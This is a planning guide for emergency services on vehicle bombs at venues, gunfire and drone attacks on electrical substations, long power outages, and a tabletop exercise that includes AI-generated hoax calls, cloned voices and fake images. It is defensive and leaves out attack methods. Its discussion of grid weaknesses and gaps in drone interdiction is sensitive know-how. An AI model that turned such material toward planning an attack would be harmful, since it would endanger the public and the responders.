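Suppose a convention center has 60 busy days a year. If an attacker would choose only among those days, each is about six times as risky as it would be if the risk were spread evenly over the year. Keeping two extra ambulances there for six hours on each busy day takes 720 ambulance-hours a year, while keeping them there around the clock all year would take 17,520, about 24 times as many.

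The risk on any one day is still tiny. Even if the fictional county's entire estimated risk of 1 in 1,400 a year fell on the 60 busy days, the risk on each would be about 1 in 84,000. That makes it hard to justify extra ambulances for bombs alone. But people in large crowds also have heart attacks, falls and heat illness, and crews already there for those emergencies can start treating bombing victims within minutes.

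The extra staff should stay until the crowd has gone. In Boston, organizers released the emergency buses at about 2 p.m. because the race was going smoothly. The bombs exploded 49 minutes later, with about 5,000 runners still on the course. Some police officers had also finished their shifts while thousands of people were still waiting for trains. At a convention center, the doors may be busiest after the last speech, when staff whose shifts were based on the printed schedule have already gone home.

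A venue can also reduce the number of people standing near traffic. It can open more doors before a popular session, have visitors line up indoors, and schedule deliveries when few visitors are around. JCAT's 2018 guide recommends screening deliveries away from the crowd. But the checkpoint must not create a new line of people beside the road.

The Portland attack shows the risk of relying too much on the event calendar. The club was closed when Whitman attacked it (AP, 2026), and he seems to have resented it for years. An attacker with a personal grievance may not care whether the building is full. A city can save its extra ambulances for busy days, but the night crew still has to know the plan, the stand-off distances and why a burning car in a lobby is suspicious.

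## Preparing for an attack on electrical substations

A substation switches electricity between lines or changes its voltage. Large ones join the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances, and small ones supply a town or a few neighborhoods. Most have no staff on site.

Damage to a substation doesn't always cut off customers, because the utility may be able to send power by another route. If it can't, the outage lasts until the utility repairs or bypasses the damage. That may take hours if it has spare equipment nearby, and far longer if it has to order custom-built equipment. An emergency manager should ask the utility both when customers will have power and how long the repairs will take, because the two answers can differ by weeks.

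### Two attacks and a failed plot

On April 16, 2013, someone fired on Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. The damage cost more than $15 million and took about 27 days to repair, but grid operators rerouted the power and avoided a major outage. Some local phone service failed, including 911. Police have never arrested anyone for the attack.

The attack in Moore County, North Carolina, hurt customers much more. Gunfire damaged two Duke Energy substations at about 7 p.m. on December 3, 2022, according to the North Carolina Department of Public Safety's *Governor Offers Reward for Information on the Destruction of Electric Utility Infrastructure* (2022). Sandhills Sentinel's *Sheriff says investigation of 2022 substation attack remains active* (2025) puts the outage at five days for 45,000 homes and businesses. It was probably closer to four, since Duke restored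 the last customers on December 7. Repairs ran ahead of schedule, according to WYSU's *North Carolina power cut by shooting could come back earlier than planned* (2022).

The 45,000 figure is a count of utility accounts, though some coverage reports it as people. Most homes have more than one resident, so a planner who prepared shelters and water for 45,000 people might have only half of what is needed.

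George (2025) reports in *Moore County substation shooting attack still unsolved 3 years later* that one woman in Moore County died after the outage interrupted her oxygen treatment. The state medical examiner ruled her death a homicide. Medics who find someone dead at home during such an outage should therefore leave the medical equipment as it is and tell the police.

Skyler Philippi planned to fly a drone carrying explosives into a Nashville substation. Undercover FBI employees joined the plot and drove to the site with him. According to the Department of Justice, FBI agents arrested him there in November 2024 with the drone powered up and an armed device beside it. He pleaded guilty and faced up to life in prison at a sentencing set for January 8, 2026.

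| | Customers who lost power | Length of outage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, 2013 | Few or none | No major outage | No arrests |
| Moore County, 2022 | About 45,000 | Four to five days | One death, no arrests as of December 2025 |
| Nashville, 2024 | None | None | Guilty plea |

Infiltration, rather than counter-drone equipment, stopped the Nashville plot. This supports the slow work of reporting and checking suspicious behavior, though one case is weak evidence of how often that work succeeds.

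### The federal security standard

Some large substations must meet a federal physical-security standard called CIP-014. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standard, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it. FERC ordered the first version in 2014, after the 2013 attack on the Metcalf substation in California.

CIP-014 covers transmission substations whose loss could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures across one of the continent's main grids. It also covers the control centers that operate those substations. The owner must assess which sites qualify, have an independent party verify the assessment, study the threats to each site, and write a security plan for outside review.

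The CIP-014 security standard leaves out most substations, including the small ones that serve only local customers. Coverage depends on how losing a site would affect the wider grid, so a substation could supply a hospital, a water plant and 45,000 homes without being covered. The standard also doesn't set a minimum list of walls, cameras or guards for the sites it covers. RTO Insider's *CIP-014* reports that panelists at a FERC and NERC conference opposed mandatory minimums. Their position has some merit because sites differ a lot, but without minimums, outsiders have little to check.

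The latest proposed revision, CIP-014-4, would make the risk assessments more rigorous without covering more kinds of sites. FERC asked for a review in December 2022, the month of the Moore County attack, and NERC found that owners were assessing their sites inconsistently, sometimes without adequate technical studies. According to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), the main changes would require owners to document their methods, model both the steady state of the grid and its behavior just after a disturbance, consider nearby facilities when they study an attack, and coordinate on jointly owned sites. The requirements for the security plans would stay essentially the same.

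NERC's board adopted the revision on June 17, 2026, and NERC sent it to FERC on July 28. It has no force in the United States until FERC approves it. The previous revision was much smaller. It removed a rule that owners keep their compliance evidence on site, and FERC approved it in June 2022 (RTO Insider, *Changes to CIP-014 Receive FERC Approval*, 2022).

A fire chief therefore can't assume that the local substation has a federally required security plan. The utility may also refuse to say which of its sites are covered. WUNC's *Regulators get few answers from Duke about substation attacks* (2022) reports that Duke executives told state regulators little in public after the Moore County attack. A chief is likely to learn more by meeting privately with the utility before any attack. The chief can ask about access, hazards, contacts and which public buildings would lose power, without asking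 about the utility's security measures.

Duke has since added monitoring and switching to its local network so that one failure doesn't leave thousands without power, and it is building another substation in the area, according to Transformers Magazine's *Mystery lingers after Moore County substation attack*. For residents, a second route for power may be worth more than a higher wall, since it also helps after storms and ordinary breakdowns.

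### Who does what

| | At the substation | During the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Switches off and grounds equipment, guides other crews, starts repairs | Estimates when power will return and restores priority sites first |
| Police | Look for an attacker, control the perimeter, collect evidence | Direct traffic at key intersections, protect other sites |
| Fire service | Protects nearby people and buildings, fights the fire once the utility agrees | Handles rescues, alarms and carbon monoxide calls |
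| Emergency management | Keeps hospitals and officials informed | Runs shelters, fuel deliveries and welfare checks |

The utility should have a representative in the unified command from the start, because police and fire commanders could otherwise agree on a plan that would electrocute someone.

### The first call

The first caller may mention only a bang, a flash, smoke or a dark street, which equipment failures, animals and storms cause far more often than gunmen do. The dispatcher should ask whether anyone heard shots or saw a drone or a person at the fence, then call the utility's control center on its emergency number, because the customer-service line is likely to be busy with outage calls.

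Most substations have a name or number on the gate, and giving it to the control center avoids confusion between two sites on the same road. The dispatcher should then ask:

- Does the utility have workers or contractors inside?
- Has it seen anything unusual at other sites?
- How soon can a qualified person get there?
- What can it switch off remotely before then?

An attack on one substation may be accompanied by attacks on others, as in Moore County, where someone damaged two on the same evening. Police can send a patrol to check neighboring sites from the road, without entering them.

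### Waiting for the utility

Fire crews should stay outside the fence until a qualified utility worker meets them, tells them which equipment is safe and agrees that they can enter. A substation can still kill when it is dark and silent. Power may be coming in from another line, some equipment can hold a charge after the utility disconnects it, and automatic or remote switching can re-energize a line. The ground near a fault can carry enough voltage to injure someone who takes a step.

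A phone call from the control center saying it has switched off a line is useful but incomplete confirmation. A commander should treat equipment as de-energized only after the worker at the site has tested it, grounded it and prevented anyone from switching it back on. This applies only to the part the worker has named.

An unstaffed substation usually has nobody inside to rescue, so firefighters who go in early risk their lives mostly for equipment that the utility may already have lost. Waiting to enter can still feel wrong to them, and it might well be wrong after a bombing where people need rescue.

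An injured utility worker inside the fence is hard to rescue because a rescuer who touches energized equipment will be injured too. Crews should call to the worker, ask the control center to switch off everything around that spot, and get instructions from another utility worker who knows the yard. It may help to agree with the utility in advance on the fastest way to shut down a whole site for a rescue, even if that cuts power to more customers.

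### A possible gunman

If anyone has reported shots, or the utility finds damage that looks like gunfire, fire crews should wait out of sight of the substation and behind something solid until police have searched the area. One of the plans in GAO's tests was for a firearm attack on the grid. A shooter can fire from outside the fence, so an empty yard is poor evidence that the attacker has gone. Police also have to search the surrounding ground, which can take a long time in the dark.

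Police face the electrical danger too. An officer who chases someone over the fence may be running toward energized equipment, and shooting into the yard could increase the danger. Officers should normally contain the site from outside and ask the utility what it can switch off.

### A drone, and who may stop it

Crews who see an unfamiliar drone should move under solid cover and report its position, direction and anything it is carrying. Someone should also ask the utility whether the drone is theirs, because utilities use drones to inspect equipment and may launch one soon after a failure. News crews and hobbyists are likely to fly drones there too. If the drone lands or crashes, nobody should touch it, and police should treat it as a possible bomb until a bomb technician says otherwise.

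Most local agencies are not legally allowed to stop a drone in flight. Jamming it, taking over its controls or shooting it down can break federal laws on aircraft, communications and computer fraud. Until recently, only a few federal agencies and local officers deputized by the FBI were exempt from those laws. The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 extended the exemption to state, local, tribal and territorial police and corrections agencies that meet federal conditions. The Justice and Homeland Security departments set out those conditions in an interim rule that took effect on July 1, 2026.

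The rule has two levels. To detect drones and issue warnings, officers take a free online course of roughly an hour, according to HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority* (2026). To disable or seize a drone, they need a two-week residential course at an FBI center in Alabama. The center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by July 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). The departments expect about 150 agencies to reach the higher level within two years, which would be under 1% of the country's police agencies.

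The text of the rule, which CustomsMobile (2026) reproduces, has several limits that matter at a substation:

- Fire departments, utilities and contractors get no power to stop drones. They can use cameras, sound sensors and radar to spot them, although radar may need a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).
- Police normally have to notify federal agencies 30 days before an operation in which they might disable a drone. For a fixed site such as a substation, one plan can cover up to 365 days.
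- In an emergency, police can act without that notice only if the drone poses an imminent risk to human life. A threat to equipment alone doesn't obviously qualify, though an outage that would endanger patients might.
- The emergency exception applies only to agencies that already have certified officers and authorized equipment. Officers with only the detection certificate may never interfere with a drone in flight.
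- The certified operator must judge that the threat is credible and that stopping the drone wouldn't create a greater danger, such as debris falling on people. An incident commander can order the operator to hold back but can't order the operator to act against that judgment.

An agency without certified officers can get help from one that has them, under a written agreement. This could work well for a threat police know about in advance but would do little against a surprise, because many small drones fly for only about half an hour and the nearest team may be two hours away. An ordinary patrol has a better chance of finding the pilot. Lawfare reasonably argues that local police will usually be first to meet a hostile drone, since federal teams can't handle every initial encounter. For now, most local police can only watch the drone and look for its pilot.

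The law is also still changing. Public comments on the interim rule closed on September 4, and the departments can revise it. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, has asked the FCC to reconsider four of its counter-drone actions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). CTIA argues that one ruling conflicts with the FCC's earlier interpretation of jamming. If CTIA wins, police might have fewer kinds of equipment available. The underlying powers expire in December 2031 unless Congress renews them.

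The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has separately proposed letting the owners of critical sites request drone restrictions over them. Such a restriction would help police tell a suspicious flight from an innocent one, because the July rule lists flying in restricted airspace as one sign of a credible threat. Mondaq, a legal-news site, notes that the restriction would not physically stop a drone or let the owner interfere with one.

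### An oil fire

Much substation equipment contains insulating oil, and a large unit can hold thousands of gallons. Water can conduct electricity back to the person holding the hose and can spread burning oil. The usual first steps are to keep people out of the smoke, cool nearby buildings from a safe position and wait for the utility.

Once the utility confirms that the equipment is de-energized, the commander can either put the fire out with foam or let it burn. Letting it burn is often reasonable if the fire can't spread and the utility has already written off the equipment. Foam makes more sense if the fire threatens other equipment that could restore power, and the utility can best judge whether it does. Few engines carry enough foam for a large oil fire, so the pre-incident plan should list where to get more and how long it takes to arrive.

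The oil can also get into drains and streams. Crews should block drains if they can do so from outside the fence, and ask the utility whether older equipment contains toxic compounds called PCBs.

### Perimeter and evidence

The police perimeter should include the places where an attacker might have stood, parked or launched a drone, which may be well away from the fence. Fire engines can easily destroy evidence in these places, so crews should use one route in and out, avoid driving on the verges, and tell police about anything they moved. Investigators in Moore County found about two dozen rifle shells at the two sites, according to WFAE's *A year after the Moore County power grid attacks, questions and challenges* (2023). They pursued hundreds of leads and offered a $100,000 reward, but the case was still unsolved three years after the attack.

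Police want to keep the site as it is, while the utility wants to start repairs. If a six-hour police closure at a site like Moore County's delayed restoration by six hours, 45,000 customers would lose 270,000 customer-hours of power. The actual delay may be much shorter, because the utility needs time anyway to make the yard safe and bring in parts. During that time, police can photograph the damage with a utility escort, then release the yard a section at a time, starting with whatever the utility needs first. Damaged parts may contain bullets or fragments, so the utility should keep any it removes for investigators.

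### The first day without power

The outage may do more harm than the attack itself, and it affects emergency services too. *Preparing for the incident we haven't imagined* (Alvaro, 2026) calls for fire departments that can keep operating when critical systems fail. Most of that work is the same whether the cause is a gunman or an ice storm, so it is easier to justify than preparing only for an attack.

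Dispatch centers usually have batteries and a generator. They receive more calls when the power fails, because alarms go off, elevators stop with people inside, and residents call 911 to ask when the lights will come back. A recorded message and a separate number for questions can divert some of these calls. Later calls often involve carbon monoxide from generators and grills used indoors, so medics should carry a detector into every home.

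Radio sites are easy to forget because they stand on remote hills and towers. Suppose a county has eight, and a fuel truck needs 90 minutes for each one. A full round takes 12 hours, so any site with less than 12 hours of generator fuel left when the truck sets out could fail before its turn. The county should rank the sites by coverage and check that the truck can reach them in snow. Cell towers may also fail after some hours, so crews shouldn't rely on phones as their only backup.

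Water pressure can hold for a while after the pumps stop, then drop. A hypothetical town that uses 50,000 gallons an hour would empty a full 1-million-gallon water tower in 20 hours. A fire crew using 1,000 gallons a minute would add 60,000 gallons an hour, emptying the tower in about nine hours. The water department should tell the fire department how much water is left, and the fire department should have tanker trucks on call before hydrants run dry. If the pressure gets too low, the town may also have to tell people to boil their water.

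Police can't staff every dark traffic signal. A city with 200 signals would need 400 officers a day, working 12-hour shifts, to cover them all around the clock. Drivers can treat most dark intersections as all-way stops, so officers should go to the few on hospital routes or fast, wide roads until public works can put up temporary stop signs there. Moore County also imposed a nighttime curfew. A curfew reduces traffic but makes life harder for people who work nights or need to check on relatives.

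Hospitals have emergency generators, but these don't necessarily run everything in the building. An emergency manager should ask each hospital what would lose power, how long its fuel would last and when it would start sending patients elsewhere. The manager should ask nursing homes and dialysis clinics the same questions. Most dialysis patients have three sessions a week, so if their clinic closed for four days, all of them would miss at least one.

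### Generator fuel

Suppose a dispatch center's generator has a 500-gallon tank and burns 12 gallons an hour. A full tank lasts 500 ÷ 12, or about 42 hours. A 72-hour outage needs 72 × 12 = 864 gallons, so a supplier has to deliver another 364 gallons.

| Length of outage | Fuel needed | Delivery needed if the tank starts full | Delivery needed if it starts 80% full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 288 gallons | None | None |
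| 72 hours | 864 gallons | 364 gallons | 464 gallons |
| 96 hours | 1,152 gallons | 652 gallons | 752 gallons |
| 120 hours | 1,440 gallons | 940 gallons | 1,040 gallons |

The tank has no room for 364 more gallons until the generator has burned that much, which takes about 30 hours. A single truck bringing all of it therefore has to arrive between hour 30 and hour 42. If the tank was only 80% full at the start, the generator stops after about 33 hours, so the truck has three hours in which to deliver the 464 gallons then needed.

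Two smaller deliveries are much safer. With the tank at 80% and two loads of 232 gallons, the first truck could come between hours 11 and 33 and the second between hours 30 and 53, a window of about 22 hours for each. The center should still aim for the early part of each window, since a truck can break down and a diesel generator that has run dry may be hard to restart.

The figure of 12 gallons an hour should come from a test with the center's real equipment running, in summer if air conditioning is a large part of the load. If the center could save enough power to cut its fuel use to 9 gallons an hour, the full tank would last about 56 hours and the delivery needed for a 72-hour outage would fall from 364 gallons to 148.

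A fuel contract helps in a wide outage only if the supplier can still deliver. The supplier may have promised the same truck to three hospitals, and its own pumps may need electricity. The county should ask which customers the supplier would serve first, where the fuel would come from, and whether a second supplier outside the area could help.

### People who rely on powered equipment at home

Some people depend on oxygen machines, ventilators or other powered equipment at home, with batteries that may last only a few hours. The federal emPOWER program publishes the number of Medicare patients with such equipment in each area, and health departments can ask for names and addresses in an emergency. The list leaves out people who aren't on Medicare, including many younger patients. Local registries and equipment suppliers can help identify some of them.

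Suppose a county has 300 such homes and five teams that can each visit four an hour. Visiting every home would take 15 hours, too long for someone with an eight-hour battery. If six people each phone ten homes an hour instead, they can try everyone in five hours. If 60 homes don't answer, the teams need three hours to visit them, and they can start while the calls are still going on. The callers should start with people on ventilators and ask everyone how much battery or bottled oxygen is left.

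These people also need a shelter with a generator and enough outlets. It can keep many of them out of the hospital, but only if they can get there, so the county's plan should include wheelchair-accessible transport. The county should open the shelter before their batteries run out, even if the utility hopes to restore power that evening.

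## Testing readiness with an exercise

An exercise is a fairly cheap way to find out whether evacuation routes, fuel contracts and emergency phone numbers work as planned, but a city first has to decide what its staff should practice.

### General or specific training

One view is that general preparedness is enough, because crews respond the same way whether a person or a chatbot wrote the attacker's plan. Several articles from 2026 support a version of this view, though none is about chatbots that plan attacks. Alvaro, a deputy fire chief, wants departments to develop adaptable leaders. Hatt (2026), in *Pinnacle 2026*, reports that the novelist William Forstchen urged ambulance leaders to prepare to make decisions when critical infrastructure fails. Slotnick (2026), in *The Day the Screens Go Dark*, similarly concludes from the November computer outages that no safeguard is immune to unforeseen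 failure.

Specific training may not be justified even if its supporters are right that chatbots will produce more capable novices and better-timed attacks. More capable novices would mostly mean more attempts of a familiar kind. A better-timed bomb would hit a fuller building, so crews would need more ambulances and a quicker call for help, as they would after a grandstand collapse. In the fictional county's main estimate, chatbots raise the likelihood of an attack by 40%. That might justify 40% more training hours on such attacks, but most departments probably spend few hours on them now, so the increase would be small.

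Crews need some training for particular attacks, because a firefighter who is skilled at house fires may still park beside a suspected bomb or climb a substation fence. That training is about explosives and electricity, and would be the same without chatbots. AI mainly changes the work of dispatchers and press officers, who may have to deal with many convincing false reports.

Suppose a city of 250,000 people has 900 police officers, firefighters, medics and dispatchers. An hour of staff time costs $90, which is close to the rate implied by FEMA's own estimate of what exercise paperwork costs. (FEMA is the Federal Emergency Management Agency.)

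| Option | Staff hours | Cost | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour class on AI-planned attacks, for all 900 | 3,600 | $324,000 | Mostly in such attacks |
| 15-minute lesson on stand-off distances and substation fences, for all 900 | 225 | $20,250 | Any suspicious vehicle or damaged substation |
| One-hour session on false reports, for 40 dispatchers and press officers | 40 | $3,600 | Hoaxes, and rumors during storms |
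| Three-hour tabletop exercise | 189 | $17,010 | Any incident that needs several agencies |

(The tabletop figure assumes 20 players and six staff for three hours, 80 hours of planning and 31 hours of paperwork.)

The last three options together take 454 hours, about an eighth of the time for the class, and will be useful more often. If the city has two incidents a year that need joint command, such as a bus crash or a large apartment fire, and a 1 in 1,400 chance of a vehicle bomb each year, its commanders will use joint command skills about 2,800 times as often as they face a vehicle bomb. The city should therefore put general skills first, add the short lessons, and skip the class unless it has a specific local threat.

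### The federal exercise method

FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) sets out the federal method for exercises. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through a simulated incident without sending out crews, which suits a new or revised plan. To find out whether crews can carry out the plan, an agency needs a drill or a larger exercise in which people perform the tasks.

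FEMA reviews the method every six years, or as needed, so planners should check for a newer edition. In June, FEMA was seeking to extend the use of its existing forms, including its after-action report form (Federal Register, 2026).

Planners should write the objectives before the scenario. FEMA wants each objective to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, city staff have to send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it. One for a bomb threat at a convention might be:

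> Within 30 minutes of the first report, the police, fire and medical commanders agree on a command site and write down one set of objectives, as the city's emergency plan requires.

Three or four of these are plenty for three hours. "Improve coordination" would be a bad objective because nobody could fail it.

The players should be the people who would make the decisions in a real incident, including the venue's duty manager, a supervisor from the utility's control center and someone from each large hospital. Utilities and hospitals are often missing, and the exercise is much weaker without them. FEMA allows a member of the exercise staff to speak for an absent organization, but a firefighter playing the utility tends to promise whatever the other firefighters want. If the utility can't come, the planners should get its answers in writing beforehand and have the stand-in use only those.

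The people who write the exercise normally don't play in it, since they know what is coming. A small agency may need them to play, in which case they have to keep quiet and let others decide. FEMA describes up to five planning meetings, but a tabletop of this size could manage with two, one to settle the objectives and one to check the finished materials.

During the exercise, players receive new information at set times in messages called injects. For each inject, the planners write down who receives it, what it says, what they expect the player to do and which objective it tests. They can also prepare a spare message to keep the exercise going if a player misses an important step, but the evaluator should still record the miss.

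FEMA recommends evaluators who know the work they are watching. A police lieutenant from the next city would suit the police table, because local officers may be reluctant to criticize their own commander. Each evaluator needs a list of tasks and a clock, and should write down what players decide and when. The facilitator should remind everyone that this is a no-fault setting, because players may otherwise defend the plan instead of finding its gaps.

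### A three-hour tabletop for a medium-sized city

In this example, the fictional city is hosting a convention, and 4,000 people are inside the venue. Someone abandons a van at the main doors, and soon afterward the power fails.

The exercise's designer chose to combine the bomb and grid scenarios. GAO tested them separately, so its report is not evidence that an attacker would combine them. Combining them lets one exercise test both plans and show what happens when they need the same people, but a bad result may have two causes. The van therefore arrives 15 minutes before the power fails, which gives evaluators some time to judge the response to the van alone. A city that has never exercised either plan should probably start with one.

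Times are in hours and minutes from the start. Players work in real time until 1:45, when the story jumps ahead.

| Time | New information | Decisions due | Pass if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Rules and roles | None | Everyone knows how to stop the exercise for a real emergency |
| 0:10 | A guard reports a van at the main doors. The driver ran away | Where the first engine stops, who orders the evacuation, which exits to use | By 0:15, the engine has a stopping point more than 400 feet away and the venue has named its exits |
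| 0:25 | Power fails in half the city, including the venue. A caller heard bangs near a substation | Who commands the second site, how to continue the evacuation in the dark | By 0:30, dispatch has reached the utility's control center. By 0:40, unified command has a site and written objectives. No crew enters the substation |
| 0:45 | In four minutes, 25 callers report gunfire at a hospital. A photo online shows the convention center on fire | How many units to send, who checks the reports, what to tell the public | By 0:55, someone at the hospital has confirmed or ruled out the gunfire. By 1:00, the city has issued a statement |
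| 1:05 | A caller with the fire chief's voice orders two engines out of the staging area | Whether to obey | The captain calls the chief back on a known number before moving |
| 1:20 | People fall on a dark stairway 250 feet from the van. Eighteen are hurt | Whether medics go in, which ambulances and hospitals to use | By 1:30, unified command has decided on entry and given its reason. By 1:40, every patient has a real ambulance and a hospital that has agreed to take them |
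| 1:45 | Six hours later, the van turns out to hold no bomb. The utility expects repairs to take three days. Dispatch has nine hours of generator fuel | Fuel, relief crews, calls to people with powered medical equipment | By 2:10, a supplier has confirmed a delivery time and each relief shift has a named commander |
| 2:15 | Review | What worked and what didn't | Every player has spoken |
| 2:45 | Corrections | Who fixes what, and by when | Each correction has one owner and a date |

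The times are suggestions, and a city should adjust them to its own plans. In 2013, Boston took 39 minutes to set up a joint command center with no site chosen in advance, so 30 minutes seems reasonable for a city with two sites already on its list.

Players can easily meet a time limit in a conference room by saying "we'd set up unified command." To make the time more realistic, the facilitator should add each commander's real driving time and count unified command as set up only when the site and the objectives are on the whiteboard. Even then, the times will be shorter than in a real incident, because nobody in the room is cold, short of sleep or struggling with a busy radio channel.

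Some criteria should count more than others. Parking next to the van or entering the substation could kill a crew, so either mistake should count as a failure of the whole exercise, while issuing a public statement five minutes late should not.

Evaluators should judge each decision on what the players knew at the time. Evacuating isn't a mistake just because the van turns out to be empty, and a commander who guesses correctly that it is empty and sends everyone back inside should fail. The stairway problem has no single right answer, so evaluators should check whether the commanders weigh the patients' injuries against the danger from the van, and whether one of them makes the decision.

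### False calls and fabricated images

The exercise includes false reports because AI makes them easy to produce in large numbers. Firehouse asks whether a department that has answered nine fake calls about a structure fire should respond to the tenth. It recommends that departments write procedures for a flood of similar 911 calls about an incident that doesn't exist, covering when to send crews anyway and how many to send.

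The city should still send fire vehicles when reports may be hoaxes, though perhaps fewer to each address at first. Suppose it has 20 vehicles and normally sends four to a structure fire. If hoaxers report fires at 20 addresses, a full response would take 80 vehicles. Sending one to each address would use all 20 and leave none for the convention center. Dispatchers therefore have to check some reports by phone or camera first, starting with buildings where they already have a number for someone on site.

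Similar wording is a weak sign of a hoax, because 25 real witnesses to a shooting would also make similar calls. Calling the number back helps a little, but an AI voice might answer. A better check is to ask someone independent of the callers, such as the hospital's security desk or a police officer nearby. Until that person answers, police should treat the gunfire as possibly real and send at least one patrol.

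The planners should hide a genuine report of a kitchen fire among the false calls. If players see only false alarms, they will learn to ignore callers. The players pass if they get a crew to the kitchen fire in the usual time.

The order from the fire chief's voice is based on another Firehouse warning, that a cloned voice could send a crew across town just before a fire in its own district. The suggested remedy is for the captain to call back on any nonstandard order or reallocation of crews, using a number or radio channel the department already has. Ordinary dispatches don't need this check, so the rule adds only a minute or so to a few unusual orders. For the exercise, someone can read the order aloud instead of cloning the chief's voice.

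The fake photo is harder, because the press officer can't prove that an image is false by looking at it. Crews outside can say whether the building is on fire, and the city can publish their report with the time and promise an update in 15 minutes. Firehouse also advises agencies to set up trusted channels for informing their own personnel. Without them, an off-duty firefighter may believe the photo and drive toward the van.

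Before the January 2025 exercise in Fairfax County, 87% of the emergency responders surveyed were slightly or not at all concerned about AI disrupting their work. Most were much more worried by the end. This increase in concern is useful for getting a budget approved, but it is a poor measure of readiness because a frightening presentation could have the same effect. A city would learn more by repeating the callback test three months later, without warning, and counting how many captains make the call.

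### Writing the script and protecting the findings

The script can leave out methods because players respond to effects. They need to know that a van is at the door and half the city has lost power, but not what might be in the van or how someone could have damaged the substation. FEMA lists the date and time of the event and the resulting damage as examples of the technical details a scenario needs.

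The planners should invent the venue and the substation, even if this makes the exercise seem less realistic, because a script based on the real ones would list their weak points. They should still use the city's real staffing, travel times and phone lists. Finally, they should check whether a stranger who found the script could use it to attack a real place, and remove any part that would help.

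Planners also shouldn't ask a chatbot for an attack plan to make the story more realistic. The players would never use the plan, and the city would have a dangerous document to protect. The chatbot's company might also suspend the planner's account or report them to the police. Official after-action reports are a safer source of realistic detail.

Every page, message and phone call should include the word "exercise," because a hospital that mistakes a message for a real one might start evacuating. The label matters most on the fake photo, which should have the word printed across the middle and stay on paper, since an unmarked digital copy could get out and mislead the public.

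The findings need more protection than the script because they describe the city's real weaknesses. A finding that the nearest bomb squad is 70 minutes away at night, for example, doesn't belong in a press release. The city can publish a short summary of the purpose, participants and general lessons, and keep the detailed gaps in a restricted document. FEMA advises keeping reporters out while players discuss sensitive matters. But the utility, hospitals and neighboring agencies need to see the gaps they are supposed to fix, and the city council needs enough detail to fund the fixes.

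### Turning findings into corrections

Many exercises test what people know without checking what resources the city has. A medical chief may explain triage perfectly and then assign 18 patients to ambulances that are listed in the plan but aren't actually available. In this tabletop, the chief has to use that day's duty roster, and the hospitals' players have to phone their own emergency departments to ask how many patients they can take. Players should also call the fuel supplier, by prior arrangement. These calls take a few minutes and may well be the most informative part of the day.

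Some kinds of capacity need a separate drill. For example, dispatch can send a test message to 20 off-duty commanders at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and count the replies after 30 minutes. If eight reply, the city should plan on having eight commanders available.

The players should review the exercise before they leave, while they still remember why they made each decision. FEMA calls this a hotwash. The evaluators then compare notes among themselves and write an after-action report with a list of corrections.

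Corrections often fail because they belong to everybody. "Fire and police should improve communication with the utility" is a typical example. These are easier to check:

| Finding | Correction | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch called the utility's customer-service line | Put the emergency number on every console and test it monthly | Dispatch manager | January 29 |
| One captain obeyed the false order | Add the callback rule to the staging procedure and test each shift | Fire training officer | March 12 |
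| The fuel supplier had promised the same truck to two hospitals | Sign a contract with a second supplier | Emergency manager | April 30 |

Each owner needs the authority to make the change, and the money if it costs anything. The dispatch manager can put a number on a console but probably can't sign a fuel contract. A senior official, such as the deputy city manager, should review the list every month and ask for evidence, such as the signed contract or the test results. If nine of 12 corrections are complete by their due dates, the on-time completion rate is 75%, which is more useful to the council than the number of exercises held. The next exercise should retest the same points, since a correction can be marked complete and still not work.

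### Money and courses in late 2026

Much of the federal money in the news had already gone out by December 2026. Carey's *FEMA awards $648M to over 1,600 fire departments, first responder organizations* (2026) reported on October 1 that FEMA had awarded $648 million to more than 1,600 fire departments and other responder organizations, an average of at most $405,000 each. A department that didn't apply has to wait for another round. FireRescue1's *FEMA announces $420M in grants for emergency management* (2026), from June, describes money for emergency response capabilities and emergency operations centers. A city can ask its state emergency management agency whether any of that money is available for exercises.

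FEMA also pays for training and exercises through its *Fiscal Year 2026 National Urban Search and Rescue Response System* (2026), but only for the agencies that sponsor the 28 national task forces. For most cities, the Homeland Security Grant Program is a better fit because it has long paid for terrorism exercises. States distribute the money, so a city can ask its state's homeland security office whether any 2026 funds are still available.

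The city should also ask which conditions apply to a grant before budgeting for it, because it could otherwise end up canceling the exercise. In July, more than 24 states sued the Trump administration over election and immigration requirements attached to billions of dollars in FEMA and homeland security grants, as FireRescue1's *Over 24 states sue Trump administration over conditions on disaster funding, grants* (2026) reports.

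A small grant may not be worth the trouble. Some FEMA grants require exercise paperwork, which the Federal Register notice estimates at 14,458 hours and $1,281,412 a year for 471 submissions, or about 31 hours and $2,700 each. The tabletop costs about $17,000, nearly all of it staff time, so many cities could run it without federal money.

Planners can get much of the training they need from FEMA. Its free online series includes two introductory courses, Introduction to Exercises (IS-120) and How to be an Exercise Evaluator (IS-130). Evaluators should take IS-130. The lead planner would benefit from the intermediate course on the federal method (0146), and a city that plans to run exercises every year might send someone to the advanced courses on design (0139) and evaluation (0131).

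Planners should look for classroom places early. FEMA had open seats in some fiscal 2026 classes in July 2025, nearly three months before that fiscal year began, according to its *New Courses Added for FY 2026* (2025). FEMA (2026) also publishes a quarterly list of training and exercises for Region 10, which covers Alaska, Idaho, Oregon and Washington, and agencies elsewhere can ask their own regional office what it offers. Joining a neighbor's exercise as an evaluator may be the least time-consuming way to prepare, since it takes a day, and it shows a planner what goes wrong in another city.
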